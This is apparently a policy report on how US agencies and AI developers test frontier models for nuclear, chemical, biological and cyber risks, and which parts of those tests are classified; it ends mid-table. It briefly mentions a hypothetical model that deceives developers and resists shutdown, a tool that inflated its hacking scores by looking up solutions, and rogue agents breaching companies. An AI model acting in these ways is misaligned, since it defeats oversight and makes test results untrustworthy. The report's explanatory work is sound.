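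NSM-25 relied on openness for safety research. It told agencies to prioritize research on AI safety, suggesting interpretability as one subject, and to seek partners in universities, companies and civil society. It also told several agencies to publish, where appropriate, unclassified guidance on known security weaknesses in AI systems.

### What the agencies carried out

Every deadline in the table fell after Trump took office on January 20, 2025. That day he revoked the 2023 executive order that had called for NSM-25, but he left the memorandum in force for more than 16 months.

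The unclassified testing is easier to trace. By May 2026 the institute, by then renamed CAISI, had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. It also convened the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which brings together specialists from across the government. According to a CAISI release, evaluators from other agencies can join its tests and regularly give feedback through the taskforce.

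This arrangement could matter in a crisis because a nuclear weapons specialist with a clearance can review an unclassified test and suggest a better question without explaining which secret makes it better. The testers benefit from some of what she knows without needing clearances themselves.

It is much harder to tell what happened on the classified side. Government nuclear specialists tested one of Anthropic's models in a top secret environment in 2024, but it is unclear whether the NSA had its tests ready by February 2025 or whether anyone finished the roadmap for chemical and biological evaluations. An agency can meet such a deadline without telling the public, so the lack of an announcement is weak evidence either way.

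### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. He complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The center's new tasks included looking for backdoors in foreign AI systems, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*.

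After the renaming, CAISI was still to lead unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that might threaten national security, and to make voluntary agreements with developers. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the office's main role as more or less the same.

In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had worked with CAISI since 2024, renegotiated their deals to match the Trump administration's priorities. Every major US developer of frontier models was then giving the government early access, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

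Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards weakened or removed, because testers learn little about what a model could do if it refuses to answer. CAISI says the agreements also "support testing in classified environments". An agency can then bring a company's model to a secure facility and give it questions that contain secrets. Only the people who write those questions or read the answers need clearances.

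CAISI did not say how many of its 40 evaluations had used classified material. Since its job was to lead the unclassified testing, most of them probably did not. If so, the evaluations are good evidence that uncleared people can do much of the government's own testing, though perhaps not the part that matters most in a given emergency.

The center has a budget of only $10 million a year. That is about one-eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the British body at almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. On either figure, CAISI would struggle to take in and direct a few hundred extra people during a crisis, with or without clearances. It also has no permanent basis in law, so an administration can reshape it at will.

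### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Its third section required a new system for testing models that are good at hacking. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, had 60 days to build it. They had to consult several other officials, including the head of the standards institute that houses CAISI, but the order does not name CAISI.

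Clause (a) requires "a classified benchmarking process" to assess models' "advanced cyber capabilities". A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to compare models' scores. The agencies must also determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order contains no number or description that would let an outsider work out the threshold.

The Director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The order's wording leaves it slightly unclear whether the Director only sets the threshold or also rules on individual models. The Director probably does both, because developers can ask whether a particular model qualifies and the order names nobody else to answer them.

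The agencies are to share their assessments "with AI developers and researchers as appropriate". This may be the most important phrase in the section for emergency staffing. It does not explicitly require recipients to hold clearances, but the ordinary rules on classified information still apply. A researcher without a clearance could therefore read an assessment only if it was unclassified or if officials wrote an unclassified summary.

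Officials seem free to write such summaries, because the word "classified" in clause (a) describes the benchmarking process, and a result alone might reveal very little about that process. A developer has to learn at least whether its model is above the threshold for the rest of the system to work. A researcher trying to fix a dangerous model would want to know more, such as which attacks it completed and how, and that information is more likely to stay classified.

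Clause (b) covers the voluntary framework. Developers can ask the government about models still in development. If a model is covered, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", whom they and the government choose together. These partners might be operators of critical infrastructure that need time to repair their systems. The public may get the model much later than the partners do, although news reports often describe the period as 30 days before public release.

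The government's access to a company's model is subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure. These requirements protect the company's secrets but do not make the model classified. An insider-risk rule might still lead to background checks on the people who handle the model.

Under clause (c), nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new AI models, so a developer can release a model without showing it to the NSA.

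However, the administration has used other powers to stop models. According to Transformer, it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, but the tests apparently had little influence on the decision. Given these actions, a company may not feel entirely free to refuse an invitation from the NSA.

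The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that under the voluntary design, major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the dangers. It adds that the federal systems holding information about the models could become a target for attackers.

The classified benchmark also covers only hacking. A model that deceived its developers and resisted being switched off, but was poor at hacking, would fall below the threshold. So the order classifies one important kind of safety test, but not work on why a model misbehaves. It contains no provision on security clearances; the closest is an instruction to expand a federal hiring program for cybersecurity specialists.

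### CAISI stops publishing

About a week after Trump signed the order, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models while agencies put the order into effect. They also told it to take down the announcement of its May agreements. The Wall Street Journal reported both instructions, citing unnamed sources, in an article that Hindustan Times carried as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

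Officials disagreed about the move. Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted security to play a bigger role in testing, while some of their colleagues thought the order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI lobbied for CAISI to keep its powers. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, worried that overzealous testing by any agency would slow the industry.

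CAISI kept testing models internally and working with other agencies. Two people familiar with its work told Transformer the same. Stopping publication did not make the center's reports classified, so in an emergency the government could show one to an outside researcher the same day.

But unpublished reports still slow down emergency work. A researcher who couldn't read CAISI's assessments of earlier models beforehand has to learn how the government tests and what it tends to find after she arrives, and she may not know which reports to ask for. Analysts told the Journal that CAISI was unlikely to keep sharing findings with other researchers if the security agencies gained more control.

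### The unpublished framework

The order's deadline for the voluntary framework was August 1, 2026. A White House official said the administration had met it and confirmed an August 4 meeting with companies, but gave no details of the framework's contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House also would not say who had seen the document or when companies would begin using it, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the announcement came weeks after rogue AI agents breached companies.

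Even Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before the meeting, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to an Axios report relayed in tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, so they had probably seen an early version but not the final one. Semafor pointed out that a company left out of the briefing might have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms.

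According to the same Axios report, the White House planned to share the most sensitive parts, the criteria for covered models and the method for assessing their hacking ability, only with developers and researchers who needed them for their work. One official added that the White House would not necessarily publish information just because it was unclassified.

That remark suggests that at least part of the framework is unclassified. If so, the administration could give that part to an emergency recruit as early as her first day, but an official would first have to decide that she needed it, which could take an hour or a month. To see the benchmark itself, she might also need a clearance.

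By September the framework was still unpublished. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review or disclose that one took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did disclose that the company had submitted its Astra model, and he called the process productive.

### Arguments about the secrecy

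The order gives no reason for classifying the benchmark, but the main argument is easy to infer. Testers measure hacking ability with particular weaknesses and techniques, so a foreign government that saw the tasks could learn which attacks the NSA can recognize and guess which ones it would miss. Some tasks might also reveal methods the NSA uses in its own operations. A dishonest company that knew the tasks and the threshold could train its model to score just below the threshold.

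This is a good argument for classifying many of the tasks. It is weaker for classifying the threshold, because a company that wants to avoid the designation can stay out of a voluntary system. It hardly applies to the framework's procedures. An adversary would gain little from knowing which office a developer should contact, and the order already discloses the length of the review.

Another reason to keep test questions private is that models may learn published ones during training and then score too well. Nondisclosure agreements can deal with that problem without requiring anyone to hold a clearance.

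In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects mainly that the NSA Director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside body to check either step. She argues that nobody with the relevant expertise is in a position to catch mistakes. She also objects that the order sets no criteria for choosing trusted partners, so nobody can properly judge whether a company should be one.

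The worry about mistakes seems well founded. AI testing is a young field, and a model's score can depend heavily on how testers prompt it and which tools they give it. When testers publish their methods, other researchers sometimes find that the test was broken. A similar error in a classified benchmark could go unnoticed for much longer. In a crisis, the government might then concentrate its extra staff on the wrong model.

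Liu proposes that the Defense Department designate federally funded research centers, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centers already have secure facilities and technical staff, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. The standards institute that houses CAISI would publish the criteria for trusted partners. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decisions.

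This would probably catch some errors with little risk to secrecy, but it would not give most AI safety researchers access to the benchmark. The assessors would themselves need clearances to examine classified tests. An interpretability researcher at a university could see the tests only if she had joined one of these centers and received a clearance well before the crisis.

Other critics care more about public accountability. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, wrote to the White House asking it to release the framework. Tim Harper of the center told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a matter for executive discretion and secrecy. He thinks this overshadows the risks to consumers, privacy and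 civil rights.

The administration could answer much of this criticism without revealing test questions by publishing its procedures, the kinds of ability it tests for and a list of the models it has reviewed. CAISI published assessments until June 2026 while testing unreleased models under agreements with their developers, so some openness is evidently compatible with useful testing.

### How NSPM-11 replaced NSM-25

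On June 5, 2026, three days after the order, Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in the military and the intelligence agencies. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026) "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 and its associated guidance.

NSPM-11 has a different purpose from NSM-25, the memorandum it replaced. It mostly aims to get advanced AI to soldiers and intelligence officers quickly, and to stop suppliers from switching off or altering systems without the government's approval. Its public text does not assign anyone the voluntary safety tests of commercial models that NSM-25 gave to the AI Safety Institute. It also omits NSM-25's instructions on testing models for nuclear risks and on the roadmap for chemical and biological evaluations.

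The tests may continue without those instructions. The NNSA can still evaluate a model under its own legal powers if the developer cooperates, and CAISI's mandate comes from the Commerce Secretary. But the agencies no longer have presidential deadlines or a requirement to send their results to one office within 30 days. If several agencies tested the same model in a crisis, nobody would be clearly responsible for combining their findings.

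NSPM-11 gave the Secretary of War (acting through the NSA Director) and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days, until October 3, 2026, to submit standard methods for testing and verifying AI used in national security. They were to do this "at appropriate classification levels". The president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director would then review the methods before publication, "where appropriate".

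This wording allows for methods at several classification levels. A general procedure for checking whether a model behaves reliably could be unclassified and public, while a test built around a particular weapon or intelligence source could be Top Secret. An outside expert without a clearance could then help improve the general procedure. The memorandum lets officials decide how much goes into the public version, and they might not publish one.

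NSPM-11 also called for a classified annex within 90 days. NSM-25 had one too, so this secrecy was not new. Either annex could contain rules on testing that would change the account given here.

The research that agencies must prioritize includes work on making AI reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behavior to pursue given objectives, which is close to the usual definition of alignment. It does not say that this research should be classified. But some of it will involve systems that run on secret networks, and researchers would need clearances to work with those systems directly.

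The public text of NSPM-11 does not mention security clearances. It directs agencies to use special hiring and pay authorities, and it briefly provides for help with companies' personnel vetting and for a reserve of outside AI experts. NSM-25 had included a modest instruction to expedite clearance procedures, which lapsed when Trump rescinded the memorandum. Its loss leaves a gap in a policy that now depends more heavily on the security agencies.

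### Changes from September to December 2026

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". After the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The order does not change what officials may classify.

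On the same day, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House. They promised internal controls on cyber, biological and chemical risks, an internal team to check those controls, and outside audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). In December, iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reported that the companies had promised to hire the auditors by the end of the year. An independent committee was due to meet by January 31, 2027.

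The auditors will examine private companies' systems, so they should not usually need security clearances. They could become a useful source of emergency staff because they will already know the models, though how useful will depend on how much the companies let them see.

Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force in October to coordinate federal policy, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The force has 120 days to report on the risks of AI, and its reported charter includes examining whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get around safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Putting an intelligence chief in charge may move more AI policy into classified channels, but this is only a guess so far.

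Meanwhile, the center lost some of its independence. The administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who heads the science and technology office. The Information, a news site, reported the plan, and Reuters relayed it in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, carried by CNA. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The Associated Press found that the center had no permanent leader and was still not publishing its research.

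A closer link to the White House could help in an emergency, because the people who test models would be near those who can order an agency to share a report or grant someone interim access. The link could also make officials more cautious about what the center tells outsiders.

Members of Congress began asking in August why the center had stopped publishing. Democrats won majorities in both houses in the November elections. Incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and the industry's ties to the White House, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Those committees could press for the framework and for CAISI's missing reports. The administration could release any unclassified parts without declassifying anything, but the NSA's benchmark would be much harder to make public.

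## Which parts of a government AI test are classified

A government test of an AI model is rarely entirely classified. The model may be a commercial product and the questions may come from textbooks, so the only classified information may be whether the model's answers are right. Someone who helps with the test needs a clearance only if their part involves classified information.

### The seven parts of an evaluation

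An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Officials can classify some of its parts and leave the rest unclassified:

- the model
- the questions or tasks
- the answer key, or the rubric that graders use
- the elicitation, meaning the prompts and software tools that testers use to get the model's best performance
- the transcripts of what the model wrote and did
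- the score
- the threshold, which is the score at which the testers start to worry

All seven appear in a trial that Anthropic described in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety report released with the model. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group had only basic internet resources, while another group could also use Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. Staff at Deloitte, a consulting firm, graded the plans with a detailed rubric. The people with Opus 4 scored 63% on average and the control group scored 25%, a ratio of about 2.5. Anthropic had decided beforehand that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. It thought the result was too close to 2.8 to rule out the danger, and it released the model with stronger protections.

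Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that any of this was classified. The company published the procedure, the scores and the thresholds, but described the rubric only in general terms, probably because a full list of the steps that matter would help someone write a better plan. It also withheld some other thresholds and results as sensitive, although it gave its complete assessment to the outside partners who tested the model.

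Material like the rubric is restricted in the ordinary sense that its holder limits who can see it, not in the sense of Restricted Data.

Outside AI experts can probably help most with elicitation, because it takes skill with models more than knowledge of weapons. It can also change the results a lot. OpenAI's *Deep research system card* (February 2025), which covers a tool that browses the web and writes reports, describes the tool's biology scores as likely lower bounds, since better prompts and software could raise them. An engineer without a clearance can build that software and try it on harmless questions, and cleared staff can then run it on the classified ones.

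This division of labor makes it harder for Anthropic to improve its prompts, which it does by studying the cases where the model failed and trying again. If those cases are in classified transcripts, the engineer has to rely on a cleared colleague's description of what went wrong, and the colleague may not know which details the engineer needs.

### Answers that only a cleared person can mark

Suppose an engineer without a clearance asks a model how to make a simple nuclear weapon more compact. Her question contains no secrets, and anyone who has read a popular history of the bomb could ask it. The model replies with two pages of materials and dimensions, but she can't tell whether the design would work.

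If the reply is accurate, it may be Restricted Data, which is classified no matter who produced it. A weapons specialist at the NNSA might see within minutes whether the design would work, but he can't tell her, because marking the reply correct would confirm a weapon design to someone with no clearance. Marking it wrong would also reveal information. If she sent him ten versions and he rejected nine, she would know which one to trust.

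So the mark on a single answer can be classified even though the question isn't and the engineer has already read the answer. A total is much safer to share, because if the specialist says that the model got 12 of 60 questions right, the engineer doesn't learn which 12. A total reveals more as the test gets shorter or narrower. For example, a perfect score on five questions about one component would confirm all five answers.

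The engineer also has a practical problem because a file on her laptop may now contain a nuclear secret. The safest way to avoid this is to have only cleared people ask such questions, and only inside a secure facility. Anthropic and the NNSA did much the same.

### What Anthropic and the NNSA each saw

NNSA specialists began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, according to Axios. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4 dates the formal partnership to February of that year, so the agreement may have come before the testing. The specialists red-teamed the model, acting as adversaries to try to get dangerous information out of it. Anthropic used its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services to prepare Claude for government use. The pilot program was due to run through February 2025 and also covered the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

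The specialists worked in a top secret environment, so they could ask the model about classified subjects and compare its replies with what the government knows. To protect nuclear secrets, the NNSA gave Anthropic "only high-level metrics and guidance", as the company put it in 2025. Anthropic did not publish the results, but it told Axios in 2024 that it planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organizations so that they could do their own testing.

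When Anthropic released Opus 4, it was not running its own nuclear risk tests and relied on the government's judgment. This protected the secrets well but made the judgment hard to check. An engineer who sees only a summary score can't tell whether the model lacked the knowledge, refused to answer, or would have done better with a different prompt. The NNSA's specialists know far more about weapons than Anthropic's engineers do, but they may know less about elicitation, which means getting a model to perform at its best. In a crisis, the most useful person to add to such a test might be an elicitation expert, who would probably need a clearance to take part.

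### How a secret judgment became an ordinary tool

After a year of red-teaming, Anthropic and the NNSA started to build a classifier that people without clearances could use. A classifier is a program that sorts text into categories, much as a spam filter does. This one labels conversations about nuclear subjects as concerning or harmless. They announced it on August 21, 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025).

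Anthropic describes how the two organizations built it:

1. The NNSA drew on its red-teaming to write a list of risk indicators, which separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that let it share the list with Anthropic's team.
2. Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier.
3. Anthropic used example prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial ones, some concerning and some harmless.
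4. Anthropic ran the artificial prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA.
5. The NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the expected labels, and Anthropic made changes and repeated the cycle.

A specialist who knows which details would help a bomb-maker can't write them down for a company, but she can describe in general terms the conversations in which they would come up. That description may be unclassified even though she needed classified knowledge to write it.

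Artificial prompts also let Anthropic protect its users' data, since it could not simply hand over real conversations for the government to label. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, there were more than 300 of these prompts, and an Anthropic spokesperson gave privacy as the reason for generating them.

In this test the classifier flagged 94.8% of the concerning prompts and none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. These are Anthropic's own figures, and the company calls the testing preliminary.

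Readers can estimate the test's mix of concerning and harmless prompts from the three figures. There were no false alarms, so every error was a missed concerning prompt. The classifier missed 5.2% of the concerning prompts, and those misses were 3.8% of all prompts. Dividing 3.8 by 5.2 gives 0.73, so nearly three-quarters of the prompts were concerning. If there were about 300 prompts, the classifier missed around 11 of about 220 concerning ones and correctly classified all 80 or so harmless ones.

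The classifier raised no false alarms on 80 harmless prompts, but by a standard statistical rule, its true false alarm rate could still be nearly 4%. Even a far lower rate would produce many false alarms on a service with millions of conversations, almost all of them harmless. Anthropic also says the prompts were clear cases, while real conversations are often ambiguous. Because the NNSA had supplied both the indicators and the examples, the test mainly measured how well the classifier had learned the NNSA's distinctions.

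The classifier raised false alarms once Anthropic used it on a portion of real traffic. During a period of news about nuclear weapons in the Middle East, it flagged people who were only discussing current events. Another Anthropic tool, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these conversations as harmless. The classifier also caught deliberately worrying prompts from Anthropic employees who were doing routine testing and did not know it was running.

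Once the classifier existed, Anthropic's uncleared staff could run it, correct its mistakes and combine it with other tools. Anthropic said it would share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build their own versions with the NNSA. In a crisis, an engineer could install such a classifier on a new model without learning any nuclear secrets.

The classifier can't replace the classified test, though, because it only detects whether someone is asking about weapons, not whether the model's reply would help them. The NNSA would still have to test a much more capable new model directly, with cleared people reading the answers.

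It is also unclear how quickly the two organizations could do this again for another danger. The red-teaming took a year, and building the classifier took another four to six months at most, depending on which starting date is right. In an emergency, specialists who already understood the threat could perhaps write a rough list of indicators in days, if an official was ready to approve its release.

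### A nuclear test without nuclear secrets

OpenAI tested its deep research tool for nuclear risk without using classified information or Restricted Data. Jake Hecla, a nuclear security fellow at MIT, wrote two sets of multiple-choice questions, which OpenAI says cannot be found online. One set has 222 questions on nuclear engineering, including enrichment, theft of material, and weapons physics. The other has 87 questions that require expert knowledge, for example on sabotaging a power plant or getting radioactive material past detectors. The tool scored 74% on the expert set, the highest score among the models OpenAI compared.

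OpenAI concluded that the tool could not meaningfully help anyone develop a nuclear or radiological weapon. It added that avoiding secret information had limited its ability to assess certain steps in developing one, and that a comprehensive evaluation would require working with the Energy Department.

This is good evidence that people without clearances can do part of a nuclear evaluation, and OpenAI is probably right about where that part ends. A model that does badly on unclassified questions about enrichment is unlikely to be a good weapon designer, so an unclassified test can rule out a weak model fairly easily. A strong model's high score shows only that it knows what an expert could learn from published sources and experience, not whether it can work out the steps that the government keeps secret. The need for cleared testers therefore grows as models improve, which would be a problem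 in a crisis involving a very capable model.

The secret knowledge is also only part of what a bomb-maker needs. OpenAI points out that fissile material is tightly controlled and enrichment facilities are expensive and hard to conceal. A model that output a good design would be alarming, but it would not remove those obstacles.

### Chemical and biological tests

Most of the knowledge behind chemical and biological tests has never been classified. People learn it by doing laboratory work, and much of it is in published papers. OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, built one set of questions about fixing laboratory procedures that go wrong, designed so that only people who had tried the procedures would know the answers. A university virologist may be better able to mark those answers than most people with a Top Secret clearance.

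The companies' tests therefore rely heavily on outside specialists. For Opus 4, Anthropic used long virology tasks that SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science helped develop, and 33 questions on biological weapons from Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience. The threshold for concern was matching or beating experts on at least 27 of the questions, and Opus 4 did so on 17. Anthropic published these totals but not the questions.

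There are good reasons to restrict such material without classifying it. A list of the points where amateurs usually fail would help an amateur. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, avoided this problem in one test by asking about unusual ways to engineer harmless organisms. The answers give some indication of a model's creativity in biology and are less helpful to anyone with bad intentions. But nobody is sure what score should cause alarm.

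Testers also share restricted questions with each other under controlled conditions. For example, the major developers get SecureBio's virology test through the Frontier Model Forum. Human experts average 22.1% on its questions, which combine text and images, and Claude models passed that score before Opus 4.

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, is a public set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and hacking. Anyone can obtain the 408 questions in its chemistry section and the correct answers. The models compared in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) scored between 58.6% and 78.2% on that section, where guessing would get 25%. The report warns that a multiple-choice score does not directly show whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry.

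OpenAI assumes that models have already seen WMDP's questions in training, and its deep research tool scored 90% on the biology ones. Many tests have also become too easy. In the RAND study *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many tasks no longer help distinguish between models. Recent gains were concentrated in the difficult tasks that should matter most for real risks. An emergency team would probably need to write new questions quickly, and the people best able to do so are working scientists, few of whom have a security clearance.

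University researchers can also measure how much a model helps a beginner. Scale Labs worked with SecureBio and researchers at Oxford and Berkeley on a study in which people without training in biology did complex biosecurity tasks on a computer. Those who had AI help did better than trained experts on several tests, and consistently better than people who had only internet search.

### What the planned classified biology tests would add

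Much of the relevant knowledge is public or in private hands, so it is fair to ask what a classified biological or chemical test would be for. Biden's 2024 memorandum, NSM-25, called for a plan for such tests. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Summary of Biosecurity Provisions in the October 2024 National Security Memorandum* (2024), the plan had to set the scope, scale and priority of the tests, protect sensitive and classified information, and make sure the methods could be maintained.

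The Department of Homeland Security's role in that scheme suggests that secrets would come in through the threat information behind a test. The department had to supply information on threats, judge whether proposed tests were feasible, and help other agencies interpret the results. For example, intelligence analysts might report that a terrorist group lacks only a way to stabilize a particular toxin. Testers could then check whether a model can solve that problem. The reason for the test would be secret, even though the chemistry might be entirely unclassified.

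A team could often split up this kind of work. A cleared official who has read the intelligence could ask an uncleared chemist to test a model on stabilizing twenty toxins, without telling her which one matters. Nineteen of the tests would be extra work, but the official would get the result he needed. This would fail if the list revealed the secret, or if the chemist needed to know what equipment the group had to judge the model's advice.

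The plan's safeguards against anyone mistaking the tests for a weapons program could delay the tests even when every question is unclassified. The organizers would have to decide what kinds of laboratory work to allow, and probably how to document it, before any extra scientists could start. Faster security clearances would not remove that step.

### DualChem

On October 28, 2026, Scale AI, a company that makes data and tests for AI developers, released results from a chemistry test called DualChem. It developed the test with CAISSI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center. Scale told FedScoop that experts curated the test's 600 questions and reviewers with PhD-level knowledge checked them (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). The questions cover molecular design, synthesis methods and other subjects.

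The questions are realistic and ambiguous, whereas older tests focused on openly harmful requests. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, gave the example of asking how to synthesize a protein, since the same process could make something useful or dangerous.

Scale tested about 30 leading models. They typically got around half of the questions right, and the best got about 67%. The models often disagreed with experts about how serious a question's possible misuse was. They usually answered even when they recognized that the answer could be misused. Sehwag's team found that models didn't refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, though the team had expected them to.

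Max Fenkell, who runs Scale's policy work, said the company published the overall results but held back the questions so that models could not learn them. If CAISSI wanted twenty more chemists to extend the test in an emergency, the chemists would probably need a contract, a nondisclosure agreement and perhaps a background check.

The government center picked chemistry as the subject and contributed its knowledge of the risks, and Scale, which had the staff and experience, built the test. Fenkell said the government has to analyze the results and make the policy decisions. This arrangement might work for a surge, because officials could turn a secret concern into a general subject and leave the question-writing to outsiders. It would still take time. This test came out 20 months after the two organizations announced their partnership in February 2025.

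### Hacking tests

Testers can usually score a hacking test without consulting anyone who knows classified information, because they can run the model's attack on a test computer and see whether it works. A cleared specialist has to judge a model's nuclear weapon design, because testers won't build the weapon to check it. Far fewer people would therefore need clearances for cyber testing, at least when the target is ordinary software.

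Many hacking tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a system and find a hidden string of text. Publicly available answers can inflate scores on these tests. OpenAI found that its deep research tool sometimes looked up hints or solutions online. When OpenAI removed those attempts, the tool's success rate fell from 56.8% to 39% on college-level exercises, and from 29.6% to 17.7% on professional ones.

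These exercises are also easier than real attacks. The model starts with one well-defined task and the information that a weakness exists. A real attacker has to find several weaknesses, use them in sequence and avoid detection. Testers therefore build cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model can attempt a whole operation without harming anyone.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Claude Opus 5 on such ranges. Anthropic's *System Card* for the model (July 2026) includes a section on the institute's results alongside five other tests of hacking ability. Two of the five are called OSS-Fuzz and Firefox 147. OSS-Fuzz is also the name of a public project that looks for bugs in open-source programs, and Firefox is an open-source browser, so researchers can examine the software themselves. In the tests, Opus 5 was better at hacking than Claude Opus 4.8 but not as good as Claude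 Mythos 5. It was much better than Opus 4.8 at finding weaknesses in software, but well behind Mythos 5 at using them in attacks.

A company can therefore get a fairly detailed picture of a model's hacking ability with a foreign government's help, and publish it. The UK institute's staff may well go through British vetting, but they don't need American clearances to test a commercial model on a simulated network.

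An outside tester often needs special access to the model. The public version of Opus 5 will look for weaknesses in source code, the human-readable form of a program, but it blocks requests to find them in compiled programs, which attackers more often have to work with. To measure how well the model does this, a researcher would have to ask Anthropic to lift the block, which Anthropic could do without involving a security agency.

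The US government's benchmark is classified under the June 2026 executive order. The secrets would mostly be in the choice of tasks. Suppose the NSA knows of a weakness in a widely used router that the manufacturer has not found. Testing whether a model can find it would be very informative, since the answer can't be in the training data. But anyone who saw the task would learn about the weakness, so only cleared people could write it, run it or read the transcript.

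Scoring would still be simple, because the attack on the router either works or fails. The NSA could tell the company that its model had passed eight of ten tasks without disclosing what they were. An engineer trying to make the model safer would then have to run unclassified tests until she found a similar ability. That might take a few days if the model is good at attacking routers in general, but she might never succeed if its ability is limited to an unusual attack that only the NSA had thought to test.

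### Nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber tests compared

In the table, "open" means anyone can see the material, and "restricted" means it is unclassified but its holder limits access. "Probably" marks an inference from how the testers work, and "unclear" marks a gap in what the government and the companies have published.

| Part of the test | Nuclear tests by the NNSA | Chemical and biological tests | Hacking tests by companies and the UK institute | Classified US hacking benchmark |
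|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Restricted by the company | Restricted when safeguards are off | Restricted when safeguards are off | Restricted by the company |
| Questions or tasks | Probably classified, apart from examples given to Anthropic | Open for WMDP; restricted for DualChem. Unclear whether the classified tests planned in 2024 exist | Partly open | Classified |
| Answer key | Probably classified | Open for WMDP; otherwise mostly restricted | Often unnecessary, since an attack works or fails | Probably classified where it describes an attack |
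| Elicitation | Unclear | Open in outline | Open in outline | Probably a mixture |
| Transcripts | Probably classified | Probably restricted | Probably restricted | Probably classified |
| Score | Restricted: Anthropic received high-level metrics | Mostly open, with some results withheld | Mostly open | Shared with developers and researchers "as appropriate" |
| Threshold for concern | Unclear | Partly open | Comparisons with earlier models are open | Unpublished |

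## Alignment research and incident investigations done without clearances

When an AI model misbehaves, the people trying to fix it mostly need information that its developer already has. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both brought in outside researchers to examine serious incidents, and neither company has said that this work required classified information. Classified information is more likely to matter when an incident reaches a government's computers, or when a foreign government might be responsible.

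### Six urgent tasks and the information they need

Technical safety work in an emergency would include at least the six tasks in the table. The last column lists cases where part of a task could involve classified information. These cases are exceptions, because officials ordinarily can't classify a company's own weights, logs and research.

| Task | Information needed | Who holds it | What might be classified |
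|---|---|---|---|
| Finding out why a model misbehaves | Records of its actions and reasoning, its instructions, details of its training | The company | Logs from classified networks; intelligence about sabotage |
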